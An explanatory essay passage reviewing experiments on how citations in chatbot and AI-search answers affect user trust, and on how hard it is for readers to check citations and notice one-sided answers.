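In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. In the "valid" version, the links led to pages that a web search had found for the answer. In the "random" version, the links came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer. Both versions showed citations as numbers in brackets, and participants saw the web address only when they moved the mouse over a number.

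Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between no citations and some was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not.

According to the paper's abstract, the increase held even for random citations, but the paper's regression is less clear. A citation added 0.39 points, but a random one added 0.27 points less. This leaves random citations only about 0.13 points above no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

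The 0.27-point drop in trust when citations were random is weak evidence that people noticed the irrelevant links. They moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. In the other 90%, they had no way of telling a random link from a valid one. The researchers also found no sign that seeing a random link lowered a person's trust in later answers. The analysis treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences between groups look more significant than they are.

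People who looked at the web address trusted the answer less. This is only a correlation, which Ding and colleagues interpret as doubt leading people to check, not the reverse. Answers with random citations that people had looked at averaged 7.55 for trust, no higher than answers without citations. The experiment recorded only whether people looked at the address, so it cannot show how opening and reading a source affects trust.

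A much larger experiment gives firmer evidence that the mere presence of references raises trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 U.S. adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and vaccines. References raised trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The text of the answers did not depend on the links, so the invalid ones gave false assurance, raising confidence without making the answers more likely to be right.

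The increase was larger among people with less education. When the nine topics were analyzed separately, it was significant for only three. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the answer, so they encourage some checking, but evidently not enough for people to tell good links from bad.

### Marking the weak claims

Li and Aral also tested a display that coloured parts of the text according to the AI's confidence. Orange marked low certainty and, in one version, green marked high certainty. Both versions lowered trust, although the one with green lowered it less. People rated the answer only as a whole, so the result does not show whether they lost trust only in the orange passages, which is the effect such a display should have.

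An AI system can also be highly confident in a claim that its source contradicts, so its confidence does not show whether the source supports the claim. Neither experiment tested a display that marks claims whose citations have failed a check, and the audits suggest that such a display would mark many claims.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recommends linking every key claim in a research report to specific evidence, showing contradictions between sources and keeping the effort of checking low. Anthropic already sells a citation feature that does part of this. According to Onweller and colleagues, it points to the exact characters in a source document. With it, the shop's manager could see "14 days for all purchases" beside the passage about online purchases and notice the mismatch in seconds.

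A GPT-5 deep research report averages about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, according to *DeepTRACE*, which comes to roughly 200 citations. Checking them all by hand, at a minute each, would take more than three hours. It is more realistic to check ten at random. If a quarter of the citations are bad, the reader has a 94% chance of finding at least one bad citation, but the chance falls to 40% if only one in twenty is bad.

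### What an open source can and cannot settle

Citation coverage counts the claims in an answer that link to a page, much as code coverage counts the lines that a test ran. Citation recall also requires someone to compare each claim with the cited page, but the page may itself be wrong. For this reason, *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns against equating better citations with greater factual accuracy.

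Some systems write the answer first and then look for sources. On a large enough web, a search for pages that support a false claim will often find some. A citation chosen this way has the same weakness as a test whose expected result was copied from the program's output, because it was selected to agree with the claim.

Readers can open a cited source and judge it without knowing how to program, which is a great advantage over code, but it has limits. In *DeepTRACE*, the researchers' software could not read the pages at about 15% of the web addresses, because they were behind a paywall or no longer existed. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which is about health information, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. A patient can often answer the first and sometimes the second.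 The third may depend on a study's design or the kind of patients in it, which many readers lack the knowledge to judge.

Omissions are harder still to detect, as they were for the marketing staff who checked AI data analyses. Venkit and colleagues measured one kind of omission using 168 questions on disputed topics. They counted an answer as one-sided if it did not contain points both for and against. GPT-5's deep research mode, the best of the tools at supporting its statements, was one-sided on 54.7% of these questions, and Copilot's equivalent on 94.8%. Some questions invited one-sided answers, such as one asking why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. But the people who ask such questions may be the ones who most need the other side, and perfect citation recall would not reveal that it is missing. The shop's manager can find both bad citations by opening all eight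 links, but will learn of an omitted rule about faulty goods only if one of those pages mentions it.
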